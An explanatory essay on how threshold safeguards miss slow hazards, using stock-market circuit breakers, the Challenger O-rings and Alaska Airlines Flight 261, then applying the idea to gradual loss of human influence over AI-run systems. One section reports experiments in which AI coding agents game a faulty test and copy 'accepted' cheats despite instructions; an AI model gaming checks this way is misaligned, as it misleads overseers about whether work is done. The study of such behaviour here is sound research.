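# Slow drift and threshold-based safeguards: how gradual hazards go unnoticed, and how to monitor a gradual loss of human influence over AI-run systems

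## What threshold safeguards catch and what they miss

Many safeguards use a level threshold, a rule that triggers action when a measurement crosses a set line. A smoke alarm sounds when enough smoke reaches its sensor, and a fuse melts when the current through it is too strong. A circuit breaker is a safeguard that automatically halts a process when a reading crosses a level threshold or jumps suddenly. These safeguards suit hazards that arrive quickly. Drift, a sustained change in one direction whose individual steps are too small to stand out, can do great damage without ever triggering them.

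Safety researchers have found drift behind accidents in aviation and spaceflight, and scholars of government have found it behind public emergencies. Since 2025 some AI researchers have argued that people could lose influence over economies and states in a similar way, as AI systems replace them in one role after another without any single replacement looking alarming. The US stock market offers a well-documented example of what thresholds can and cannot do, which anyone monitoring for such a loss needs to know.

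### The market-wide circuit breaker

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. The next year the financial industry adopted a common rule for stopping all US share trading at once (Connault 2020, on the blog of the stock exchange IEX).

The rule has four parts. Its measurement is the S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 companies, which its publisher recalculates every second of the trading day. Its reference is the index's closing value on the previous day. Its three lines are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from that value. Its action is to halt trading. Under the current rule, trading stops for at least 15 minutes at 7 percent and again at 13 percent if the fall comes before 3:25 in the afternoon, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent (NYSE, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ*, 2024). A smoke alarm has the same four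 parts, with clean air as the reference.

The Nasdaq and NYSE Arca exchanges add an overnight session from 6 December 2026, with a separate 20 percent limit on how far a stock's price can move during it. The regular session and its closing prices stay as they were, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026).

The breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic reached the markets. On 9 March the index had fallen 7 percent by 9:34:13 a.m., and trading stopped. The exchanges began to reopen at 9:49:13. On 16 March the index reached the 7 percent threshold one second after the opening bell. These timings come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US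 markets.

People had set the threshold years earlier, in calm conditions, so no official had to decide on any of those mornings whether the fall was bad enough to halt trading. Everyone in the market also knew beforehand that a 7 percent fall would trigger a halt and how long it would last. After the halts, a task force considered loosening the rule for the chaotic first minutes of the day but left it unchanged, which the MWCB Working Group attributes to the rule's "familiarity, certainty, and simplicity".

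It is less clear whether the halts did any good. The Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the SEC agreed that the mechanism had worked as designed (more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading in good time) and saw no sign of harm, but it found the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, which left too little earlier trading for comparison, and price swings usually shrink during the morning anyway. Prices also kept falling after the halts, and on 16 March the market closed 12 percent down.

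A threshold can also affect behaviour. In 2016 an advisory committee pointed to evidence from China that selling intensified as prices neared a 7 percent limit, because traders rushed to sell before trading halted. The Working Group found no such effect in March 2020, when the index fell well past 7 percent each time, with no sign of being pulled toward that figure.

### A slow fall

Suppose the market falls 1 percent a day. An index that loses a fraction *d* of its value each day stands at (1 − *d*)^*n* of its starting value after *n* days. With *d* = 0.01 and *n* = 60, that is 0.99^60, or about 0.547. The market has lost 45 percent of its value in 60 trading days, roughly three months, but the breaker never trips because the market never falls more than 1 percent from the previous close. Even a market that fell 6.9 percent every day, with no deeper dip before the close, would lose half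 its value in ten days without a halt.

The thresholds miss this fall because the baseline resets each day, not because they are set too high. If each day's price were instead compared with the close before the slide began, the same fall would cross the 7 percent threshold on the 8th day, the 13 percent threshold on the 14th and the 20 percent threshold on the 23rd.

In a rough historical equivalent, the S&P 500 fell 57 percent between October 2007 and March 2009, by the figures in Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession*, without triggering a market-wide halt. The SEC (2011) stated that the circuit breakers had tripped on only one day, in 1997, since their adoption in 1988. Texas Public Radio (2020) likewise reported that the halt of 9 March 2020 was the first since 27 October 1997.

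In 2008 the thresholds were higher than today's, at 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the exchanges applied them to the Dow. Some of the daily losses in that decline were also large. On 29 September 2008 the S&P 500 lost 8.8 percent, which would probably have triggered today's first threshold and stopped trading for 15 minutes. The exchanges would then have measured the next day's losses from the new, lower close. Spread evenly over about 350 trading days, the whole decline averages about a quarter of a percent a day. The Working Group puts the average daily move in the first three weeks of February 2020, before the panic, at 0.7 percent. A daily loss a third that size would be very hard to tell from ordinary variation.

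The breaker is still a reasonable design. It gives traders time to take stock during a sudden plunge, and it need not stop a long fall in share prices, which may be a sensible response to bad news. But relying on this type of safeguard is a problem when the hazard moves slowly.

### How slow hazards get through

A slow hazard can escape a threshold because the threshold is set too high, because the baseline moves with the hazard, or because nobody measures the quantity that is changing. Each problem needs a different fix, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. For instance, halving the stock-market circuit breaker's first threshold from 7 to 3.5 percent would do nothing about a fall of 1 percent a day, because the breaker measures each day's fall from the previous day's close.

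A threshold is too far off if harm begins well before it is reached, but the right level is hard to find. In 1988, the lowest threshold for halting US stock trading was a 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12 percent. Share prices rose while the threshold stayed the same, and by July 1996, according to the SEC, 250 points was only 4.5 percent. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points in 1997. That October, a fall of about 4.5 percent triggered the first halt, which the industry thought unjustified, so the lowest threshold went up to 10 percent. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Trading never halted, the consensus afterwards was that it should have, and the threshold came down to 7 percent.

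Rising prices had made the 250-point threshold too sensitive. That error is easier to notice than the opposite one, because an oversensitive threshold eventually halts the market for no good reason. If prices had instead halved after 1988, it would have taken a fall of about 24 percent to reach 250 points. The safeguard would have become much weaker without anything alerting people to the change.

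Governments also have thresholds, though few are numerical. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, describe public bodies that keep risk management and crisis management apart. The risk managers look for threats they can define and whose probability they can estimate, while the crisis managers look for urgent events. A slow, ill-defined threat can go unmanaged for years because the risk managers give it little attention and the crisis managers turn it away for not having reached their threshold.

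When a safeguard measures change from a moving reference, the position of the threshold hardly matters for slow declines. Each day's market close, however low, becomes the reference for the next day, so earlier losses no longer count. This works for a rule meant to catch panics within a single day, but not for detecting anything slower. Any alarm that calculates what is normal from recent data has the same weakness, because a slow enough change shifts the average before the gap between the two grows large. People do something similar when they judge this year's practice by last year's, which is part of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

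A safeguard can also miss a change because nothing measures it. The circuit breaker tracks only one number, a share index. Much of the trouble in 2007 lay in mortgages that borrowers could not repay, and a rule based on share prices could not detect that until the damage had reached share prices. The index is also an imperfect measure of the market. Connault found that the S&P 500 lagged behind the market on 9 March 2020 because the index uses the previous day's close for any stock that has not yet traded, and many stocks on the New York exchange open late. With up-to-date prices, the breaker would have tripped at 9:30:01, about four minutes earlier than it did. In that case the index caught up within minutes, but for many slow hazards nobody has built an index.

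### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to "widely shared societal values or life-sustaining systems" that develops over time and from place to place. Precursor events foreshadow it, political and social attention to it varies, and the authorities don't address it adequately. Their 2021 book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, lists this "partial or insufficient response" among the marks of such a crisis. One of their examples is antibiotic resistance, which builds up over many years of overprescription and surfaces here and there, as in a hospital outbreak.

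The idea grew out of Paul 't Hart and Arjen Boin's 2001 typology, which sorts crises by how fast they begin and how fast they end.

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the classic fast-burning crisis, with a clear beginning and end. A long-shadow crisis starts just as abruptly but lasts much longer, while a cathartic crisis builds slowly and ends quickly. Climate change is a slow-burning crisis, which both develops and ends gradually. In 2021 the three authors linked the creeping crisis slightly less closely to this typology, calling it "akin, but not perfectly aligned" to the slow-burning kind. Their concept also covers how people respond to the crisis. It may go undetected, or everybody may acknowledge it as urgent and still not deal with it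 fully.

Boin and colleagues therefore distinguish the build-up of the threat, which continues whether or not anybody notices, from the attention people pay to it. This distinction is useful, but their definition of a creeping crisis also includes a failure of response, so a slow threat that the authorities handled well would not count as one. Someone designing a monitoring system needs to recognise the hazard before the response has failed, so the build-up is the part that matters to them.

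During a creeping crisis, precursor events such as forest fires or hospital infections cross someone's alarm threshold and get a response. If the response works, attention may fade while the underlying threat grows again. In the Netherlands, experts warned about organised crime for years while a series of public killings took place. Politicians professed shock and called for a broader approach only after the murder of the lawyer Derk Wiersum in September 2019.

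A single organisation can drift in a comparable way, moving toward an accident through small decisions that each seem sensible to the people making them at the time. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this "drift into failure". The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000 is a standard example.

Gradual disempowerment would be a similar process on the scale of a whole society. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this name to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states caused by AI replacing people step by step, with no sudden takeover. Human influence here is how much people's wishes and decisions change what a system does.

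## How organisations drift toward failure in small, approved steps

The idea that disasters build up slowly inside organisations goes back at least to 1978, when the sociologist Barry Turner published *Man-Made Disasters*. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text on industrial safety, summarises Turner's account as an incubation period before the event, in which latent errors accumulate. A latent error does no harm until something else goes wrong, which explains the delay between the mistakes and the damage. It doesn't explain why most of the mistakes would move an operation in the same direction. If people erred at random, some changes would make the operation safer and others more dangerous, with no steady trend.

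### Cost, workload and the margin of safety

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a reason in 1997. He pictured an organisation as moving around inside three boundaries. The operation fails economically and shuts down if it crosses the first, the work becomes more than the staff and equipment can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Inside these boundaries people experiment all the time, because no set of procedures covers every situation. They try shortcuts, change the order of tasks, or put off a job until they can combine it with another.

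The experiments may point in every direction, but managers facing competition keep the ones that save money, and workers keep the ones that save effort. These choices move the operation away from the boundaries of cost and workload, and therefore toward the boundary of safe performance. This can happen without anyone wanting more risk or even being careless. Rasmussen called the result a "systemic migration of organizational behavior toward accident".

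Some boundaries are also much easier to notice than others. A firm that is losing money can see it in the monthly accounts, and overworked staff complain or leave. But accidents are so rare that operators have little evidence of where safe performance ends, and that point can shift with new equipment or changes in the organisation.

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this a feedback imbalance. An airline can measure and price an early arrival, but it can't easily measure how much safety it gave up to arrive early. Once the plane has landed, the decision looks safe.

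A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each flight of a spacecraft has a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of completing 24 flights in a row is then 0.96^24, or about 38 percent, so a spacecraft too dangerous to board could quite easily have a perfect record. NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 missions before the Challenger disaster in January 1986.

### The Challenger O-rings

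The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Vaughan studied how NASA had come to regard the shuttle as fit to launch, and in 1996 called the process the normalization of deviance.

NASA had known about the weakness for years. Engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of the 24 earlier missions, according to Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They found it nine times in the last ten flights before the disaster, mostly with signs of leaking gas. The backup, secondary O-rings had begun to erode too. NASA classed the part as Criticality 1, meaning that its failure would probably lead to the loss of the crew or the vehicle. That classification constrained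 launches, but managers repeatedly waived the constraint because the previous missions had returned safely.

One of the booster managers explained afterwards that NASA had come to expect the seals to erode, so erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". NASA had compared the risk with that of earlier launches and found no significant difference. But seals had eroded on 14 of those launches too, and each was a departure from the design, which had aimed for no joint failures at all.

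On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, NASA's contractor, worried about the cold. The forecast was −1 °C, and they had too little data to judge how the seals would perform below 12 °C. Managers told them to provide evidence and did not accept the missing data as a reason to wait. By then, a long string of successes had shifted the burden of proof onto whoever wanted to stop. The backup seal offered little protection because, as Haavik (2021) points out in *Debates and politics in safety science*, the same weather affected both O-rings.

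It matters for monitoring that NASA's engineers had recorded the erosion, which was growing in both frequency and size. NASA came to treat damage it had once considered an anomaly as part of a normal flight. A 2013 study by Dillon and co-workers, described by Sedlar and colleagues, charted the anomalies that NASA reported over the life of the shuttle programme. Reports declined before the loss of Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. The researchers think this was because people had stopped regarding some anomalies as worth reporting, not because they had fixed them.

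The Columbia accident fits that reading. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item" a few months before a piece of foam punctured the shuttle's wing. A safety office that counted only reports would have seen improvement in both periods.

### Practice leaves the rule, or the rule moves

The organisational theorist Scott Snook described another kind of gap, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", which he called practical drift. People adjust their work to local conditions, the adjustment seems to do no harm, and repetition makes it legitimate. Snook found this drift in a 1994 shooting, when the pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing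 all 26 people aboard. The equipment for telling friend from foe had partly failed, communication with the air controllers was poor, and the forces in the zone had coordinated badly, with responsibility spread thinly among them.

An auditor could in principle detect practical drift by comparing how people work with the written rules. This fails when the organisation keeps changing the rules to match what people do. NASA's waivers were formal decisions, and in Dekker's main example, the airline changed its maintenance schedule with the regulator's approval.

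Dekker's theory of drift into failure combines these accounts. Ordinary employees doing ordinary work have to keep the operation both safe and in business, and these aims conflict. They make changes in small steps, and each step that goes well becomes the starting point for the next. Dekker adds that the regulators, manufacturers and maintenance committees meant to protect the operation take part in the drift by approving these steps, using the same incomplete information as everyone else.

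He also concludes that once an organisation has made a departure routine, its staff have no reason to report it as an incident, however willing they are to speak up.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. On this aircraft, a long screw called the jackscrew turns inside a nut to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps point the nose up or down. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so its threads wear away first, and grease slows the wear. During the flight the last of the threads sheared off, and the aircraft had no fail-safe mechanism for that event.

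Two maintenance tasks guarded against it. Mechanics greased the jackscrew at set intervals and, much less often, checked its end play, which is how far the screw can move within the nut and indicates how much thread has worn away. Alaska lengthened the intervals for both tasks. The table gives the lubrication intervals from the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes. The percentages and multiples are calculated from those intervals.

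| Year | Lubrication interval (flight hours) | Change from the previous interval | Multiple of Alaska's 1985 interval | Multiple of 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | – | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 500 | −29% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | +59% | 3.6 | 8.5 |

The 300 hours in the last column come from a 1964 document in which the manufacturer, Douglas, specified lubrication every 300 to 350 hours for the DC-9, the forerunner of the MD-80 series. Dekker starts his account there and describes a step-by-step increase from 300 hours to 2,550, almost a factor of ten.

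The NTSB's figures show a less steady increase. Douglas's maintenance planning documents recommended 600 to 900 hours, so Alaska's 700-hour interval in 1985 was within that range and its 500-hour interval in 1987 was stricter than Douglas advised. Dekker's account omits that reduction and puts the 1987 interval at 1,000 hours. At least one step was large, since the interval doubled in 1988. The total increase was 3.6-fold from 1985, 5.1-fold from 1987, or 7 to 8.5-fold from the 1964 document. The change was large by any of these measures, but someone who compared each interval only with the previous one would not have seen how large.

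Nobody seems to have made the longer comparison. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, the board reported that it could not determine what justification Alaska had offered for the changes of 1988, 1991 and 1994, if any. In 1996 the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The industry process behind that recommendation had not considered the earlier 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska's 2,550 hours therefore sat comfortably inside the current standard, because the standard had drifted too. (Regulators of medical devices face a related difficulty when they approve one product for its likeness to the last.)

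The interval between wear checks also grew, from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 6,400 in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996. These were increases of 28 and 49 percent, or 91 percent in total. In its letter, the NTSB put the total at "almost 200 percent", apparently because 9,550 is 191 percent of 5,000. Dekker's series begins at 2,500 hours, but that was the interval between larger inspections called C checks, and Alaska checked for wear only at every second C check.

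Measuring the interval in months helped to hide the 1996 increase. The interval went from 26 to 30 months, a rise of 15 percent, but the airline was also flying its planes more hours each month, and threads wear with use. Alaska was the only US carrier without a limit in flight hours on this check.

The FAA approved the 1996 change as part of a package. Alaska had submitted the maintenance histories of five aircraft to support longer intervals between C checks, and the interval for the end play check was lengthened with them, without separate analysis. The decision is an example of Dekker's feedback imbalance. According to the NTSB, the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the jackscrew's lack of any significant maintenance history as reason enough to inspect it less often.

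The savings, by contrast, were easy to calculate. Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated that a proper lubrication took about 4.5 person-hours. Lubricating every 2,550 flight hours instead of every 500 would save roughly 65 person-hours per plane over 9,000 flight hours.

### A check that left no trace

The end play check worked as a level threshold. Play of up to 0.040 inch was acceptable, and anything more meant replacing the assembly. Mechanics did not have to record readings within the limit until July 2000, after the crash. A plane therefore passed in the same way whether the reading was 0.012 inch or 0.039 inch.

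The manufacturer had known for decades that the nut could wear quickly. In 1967 it described six assemblies wearing at roughly six to seven times its benchmark, which was the rate of 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours on an earlier model, the DC-8. It changed the materials, introduced the end play check and set the 0.040-inch limit. In 1984 it told airlines about three more worn assemblies and reminded them to lubricate every 600 hours. In 1991, after another case, it repeated the advice in a letter that Alaska's maintenance department received.

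Mechanics last checked the accident aircraft in September 1997. The day shift measured 0.040 inch of wear, exactly the limit, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the plan and ordered a recheck, because a reading at the limit was still acceptable. The recheck gave 0.033 inch five times, and the plane went back into service. The mechanic who made the first measurement later told investigators that he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old, but that comparison with the rest of the fleet existed only in his memory.

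A simple calculation would have favoured the first plan. Even a nut at 0.033 inch would reach the limit after 7,000 more hours at the benchmark wear rate, or after about 5,400 hours at 0.0013 inch per 1,000 hours, the MD-80 average in a survey the manufacturer published in 1991. The next check was 9,550 hours away, so a nut could pass under Alaska's rule and still be likely to exceed the limit well before that check. The inspector who had ordered the replacement made much the same point to the NTSB. The readings were also less exact than they seemed, because some of the airline's home-made tools gave results up to about 0.005 inch lower than the manufacturer's.

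The plane crashed nearly 9,000 flight hours after the check. The NTSB attributed the nut's wear to insufficient lubrication, so the long intervals were not the only cause. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. Dekker thinks the jackscrew may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

The longer interval made such a lapse much more serious. One missed job leaves the jackscrew without fresh grease for 1,000 hours if lubrication is due every 500 hours, and for 5,100 hours if it is due every 2,550.

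There are also hints of Snook's practical drift. The mechanic responsible for the last lubrication thought the job took about an hour. When investigators asked how he determined that he had done it properly, he answered, "I don't." Without earlier records, it is impossible to tell whether mechanics used to take longer.

### Hindsight and failed controls

This history is easy to read as drift because the plane crashed. All organisations adjust their procedures in response to experience, and most adjustments turn out well. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued in 2009 that variation in how people work normally leads to "a drift to success", as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Dekker himself had warned in 2004 that there may be as many departures from procedure behind a good safety record as behind an accident. An investigator who works backwards from a wreck will nearly always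 find a series of small departures, but the same search might also have found one where nothing went wrong.

US Airways also lubricated its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Inspections after the crash found six reportable problems among Alaska's 34 planes of this type and none among US Airways' 62. If the two fleets had been equally prone to problems, the chance of all six being in Alaska's would be about 1 in 700. Something other than the interval probably differed, perhaps how well the mechanics did the job.

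This weakens any claim that the interval alone predicted the outcome. It weakens the NTSB's argument less, because that argument was about tolerance for mistakes. An airline that always greases its jackscrews properly can run with a thin margin for years, but to the people who work there, its good results look the same as those of an airline that has only been lucky so far.

Other critics accept that something went wrong gradually but object to the word "drift", which can make an accident sound like no one's fault. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that the board blamed specific organisations. In the board's view, the FAA had repeatedly allowed longer intervals without good reason, and its surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. Stoop's *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift a "mystifying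 construct" that disregards engineering design principles and the economic forces behind optimisation.

Dekker writes that Alaska Airlines broke no rules when it extended the interval between wear checks, which seems correct. But in 1997 the airline changed the type of jackscrew grease using a form that lacked required signatures. Neither its past nor its present director of engineering could explain to the NTSB how the change had gone through. Emphasising normal people doing normal work can draw attention away from lapses like that one.

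Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the psychologist James Reason's older "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when several barriers fail together, each failure being necessary and none sufficient. Hopkins grants that hindsight distorts judgement when the aim is to assign blame, but considers it an advantage when the aim is prevention, because investigators can learn things that the participants did not know. He is responding to Dekker's criticism of Reason rather than to the idea of drift, but the argument applies there too. An investigator can list the controls that Flight 261 lacked, such as a flight-hour limit on the wear check, a separate analysis for a critical part and a record of the readings, without a general theory of drift.

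Dekker replies that such a list gives people something to fix but doesn't explain why nobody at the time saw the faults as faults. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson offers a theory that joins the two views. As Dekker presents it, safety depends on each level of an organisation, from regulator to workshop, setting limits on the level below and getting reliable information back. Drift is the gradual loosening of those limits by people whose picture of the operation is out of date. On this account, missing controls are a result of drift, so there is little need to choose between the two views, though the list of controls is more useful to a designer.

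### What would test the theory

Hindsight may be enough to prevent a repeat of the same accident. Monitoring an organisation is harder, because many things are changing slowly at once, most of them harmlessly, and accident reports don't show how often similar changes ended well. The wider literature is not much help. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on the normalization of deviance in high-risk industries and found the field mostly conceptual, so they did not use a standard tool for grading the evidence.

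A proper test would select organisations regardless of whether they had had accidents. Researchers would decide beforehand which quantity represents the margin, which direction counts as drift and where to start measuring. The theory predicts that organisations which have moved furthest from their starting point will have more accidents or near misses, even if every step was small and approved. Finding no such difference would count against the theory. The theory also predicts that reports of an anomaly will fall while the anomaly persists or grows. Attempts to measure Rasmussen's drift in software are a first step towards such a test.

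McDonnell Douglas almost had suitable data. In December 1990 it asked operators of DC-9s and MD-80s how often they lubricated their jackscrews and how fast the nuts wore. Ten DC-9 operators and 11 MD-80 operators replied, but the results it sent out in 1991 gave only an average for each type of aircraft, so nobody can tell from them whether operators with longer lubrication intervals also had more wear.

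### Accepted cheating among AI agents

No one can rerun the Challenger launches without the waivers, but researchers can do something similar in experiments with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

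The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They had instructions not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in this record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

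Vaid could then change the label without changing the code. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 percent still copied it. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 cheated.

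Timing also mattered. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it. The Thiokol engineers also objected to something their organisation had already approved many times.

These results support one part of Vaughan's account, that acceptance without bad consequences makes a known violation more likely to recur. They also suggest that rejecting a violation may not undo its influence. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. They may have done so partly because they saw a method that worked in the record, which is a simpler explanation than a change in norms.

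The resemblance to normalization of deviance has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were of one kind, and one of the six commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. The habit also did not last well, whereas NASA tolerated eroded seals for years. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

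The experiments also couldn't show gradual drift like the growing damage to the O-rings or the lengthening intervals at Alaska, because agents could only break the rule or keep it. Testing for gradual drift would require a task with a numerical limit that agents could exceed slightly, so that later agents could treat the accepted excess as their new starting point.

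## Is the gradual loss of human influence over AI-run systems a hazard of this kind?

Some AI researchers fear that people could gradually lose influence over AI-run systems, mostly through steps that break no rule. Such steps give an auditor no breach to find, unlike an AI agent's cheating on a test. For example, an insurer lets software settle small claims, a ministry uses it to draft regulations, and both get faster and cheaper results.

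*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true, is that the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Anyone who wants a profitable factory or a strong army therefore has to keep many people fed, trained and reasonably willing. If AI could do the work instead, that need would disappear, and votes and purchases would lose much of their force too.

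### How the losses would reinforce one another

The argument is clearest for the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output and that labour has received about 60 percent of that output for over a century. People earn money because their work is useful, they spend it on what they want, and firms produce what they buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other work. AI that did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply would leave them little to move on to. Their incomes would fall, and firms would produce for whoever still had money. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would lose business to one that didn't. The shift could begin before AI is able to do the work, because few people will train for years for a job they expect AI to take.

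Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Oil states hint at what happens when this dependence weakens, since rulers funded by oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Rulers also have to consider that police and soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would weaken that check.

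Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of the material in circulation. Culture is the hardest part of the argument to assess, because it also shapes what people want. People whose tastes had adapted to machine-made culture might report that they were getting exactly what they liked.

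These systems can keep each other in check, as when states regulate markets, but companies can also use their money to shape policy and public attitudes. The tobacco industry did this for decades, and AI companies could do the same. Remedies may also only shift the weakness from one system to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

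A toy calculation shows how much these links could matter. Let *x* be the share of their original influence that people still have in each of three systems, and suppose they lose 3 percent of it every year. After 20 years they have 0.97^20, or 54 percent, left. Now add a spillover, so that the yearly loss rises by one percentage point for every 10 percent of influence already lost in the other two systems:

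*x*(next year) = *x* × [1 − 0.03 − 0.1 × (1 − *x*)]

After 20 years people have only 26 percent of their influence left. The yearly loss has climbed from 3 percent to 10 percent, but never by as much as half a percentage point in a single year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real spillover. Still, someone who watched only one of the three systems and assumed a steady rate would badly underestimate the total loss.

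People could lose influence without any AI system rebelling, because each one may do what its owner asks while the overall system moves away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues stress this point, and they also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people command a shrinking share of resources and decisions, though they may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues regard both as a loss, but only absolute disempowerment would show up in ordinary measures of welfare.

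All this is an argument from incentives and historical parallels, and the authors attach no probability or timetable of their own to it.

### A slow build-up with a sudden end

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller AI-related harms wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

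Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices as entry points, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and governments can't coordinate because hardly anyone trusts them. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same attack.

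The process Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without such a trigger. It can leave people comfortable and powerless, with nobody able to say when they lost their influence. The two accounts would therefore require monitoring different margins. For Kasirzadeh, the margin is how large a shock society could survive, while for Kulveit and colleagues it is how much people's decisions still change the outcome.

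Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it is realistic and encourages better monitoring. This only partly answers the objection, because a model can be realistic without providing a usable warning, and she leaves where the critical thresholds lie to other work.

### Six criteria for a slow hazard

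The accidents and creeping crises described so far suggest six criteria for a hazard of this kind. Each criterion needs a possible finding that would show it isn't met, or almost any change would qualify.

| Criterion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, separate steps | People approve each change on its own, and none looks alarming | One decision brings about most of the change |
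| Local success | Each step brings a benefit that makes the next easier to approve | Steps disappoint, and people reverse them |
| Moving reference | People compare the present with the recent past | Someone keeps the original comparison and uses it |
| Precursor events | Smaller failures point to the larger problem | Smaller failures have unrelated causes |
| Insufficient response | Warnings lead to local repairs or nothing | Warnings change the overall direction |
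| Unknown boundary | Nobody can say how much further is safe | Tests or experience have located the danger point |

Gradual disempowerment fits the pattern of small, separate steps fairly well. Millions of firms, agencies and households each decide what to hand over to AI systems, and nobody decides how much is handed over in total. There could be exceptions, such as a law that automated a whole ministry at once, but a step that large would at least attract attention.

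Losing influence over AI-run systems gradually is most like other slow hazards in that each step can work well when judged by itself. At Alaska Airlines, longer maintenance intervals saved labour, and the planes kept landing safely. Handing work to AI may also improve the service itself. The people who approve the next step will often have good evidence that the last one worked, at least by the measures they chose.

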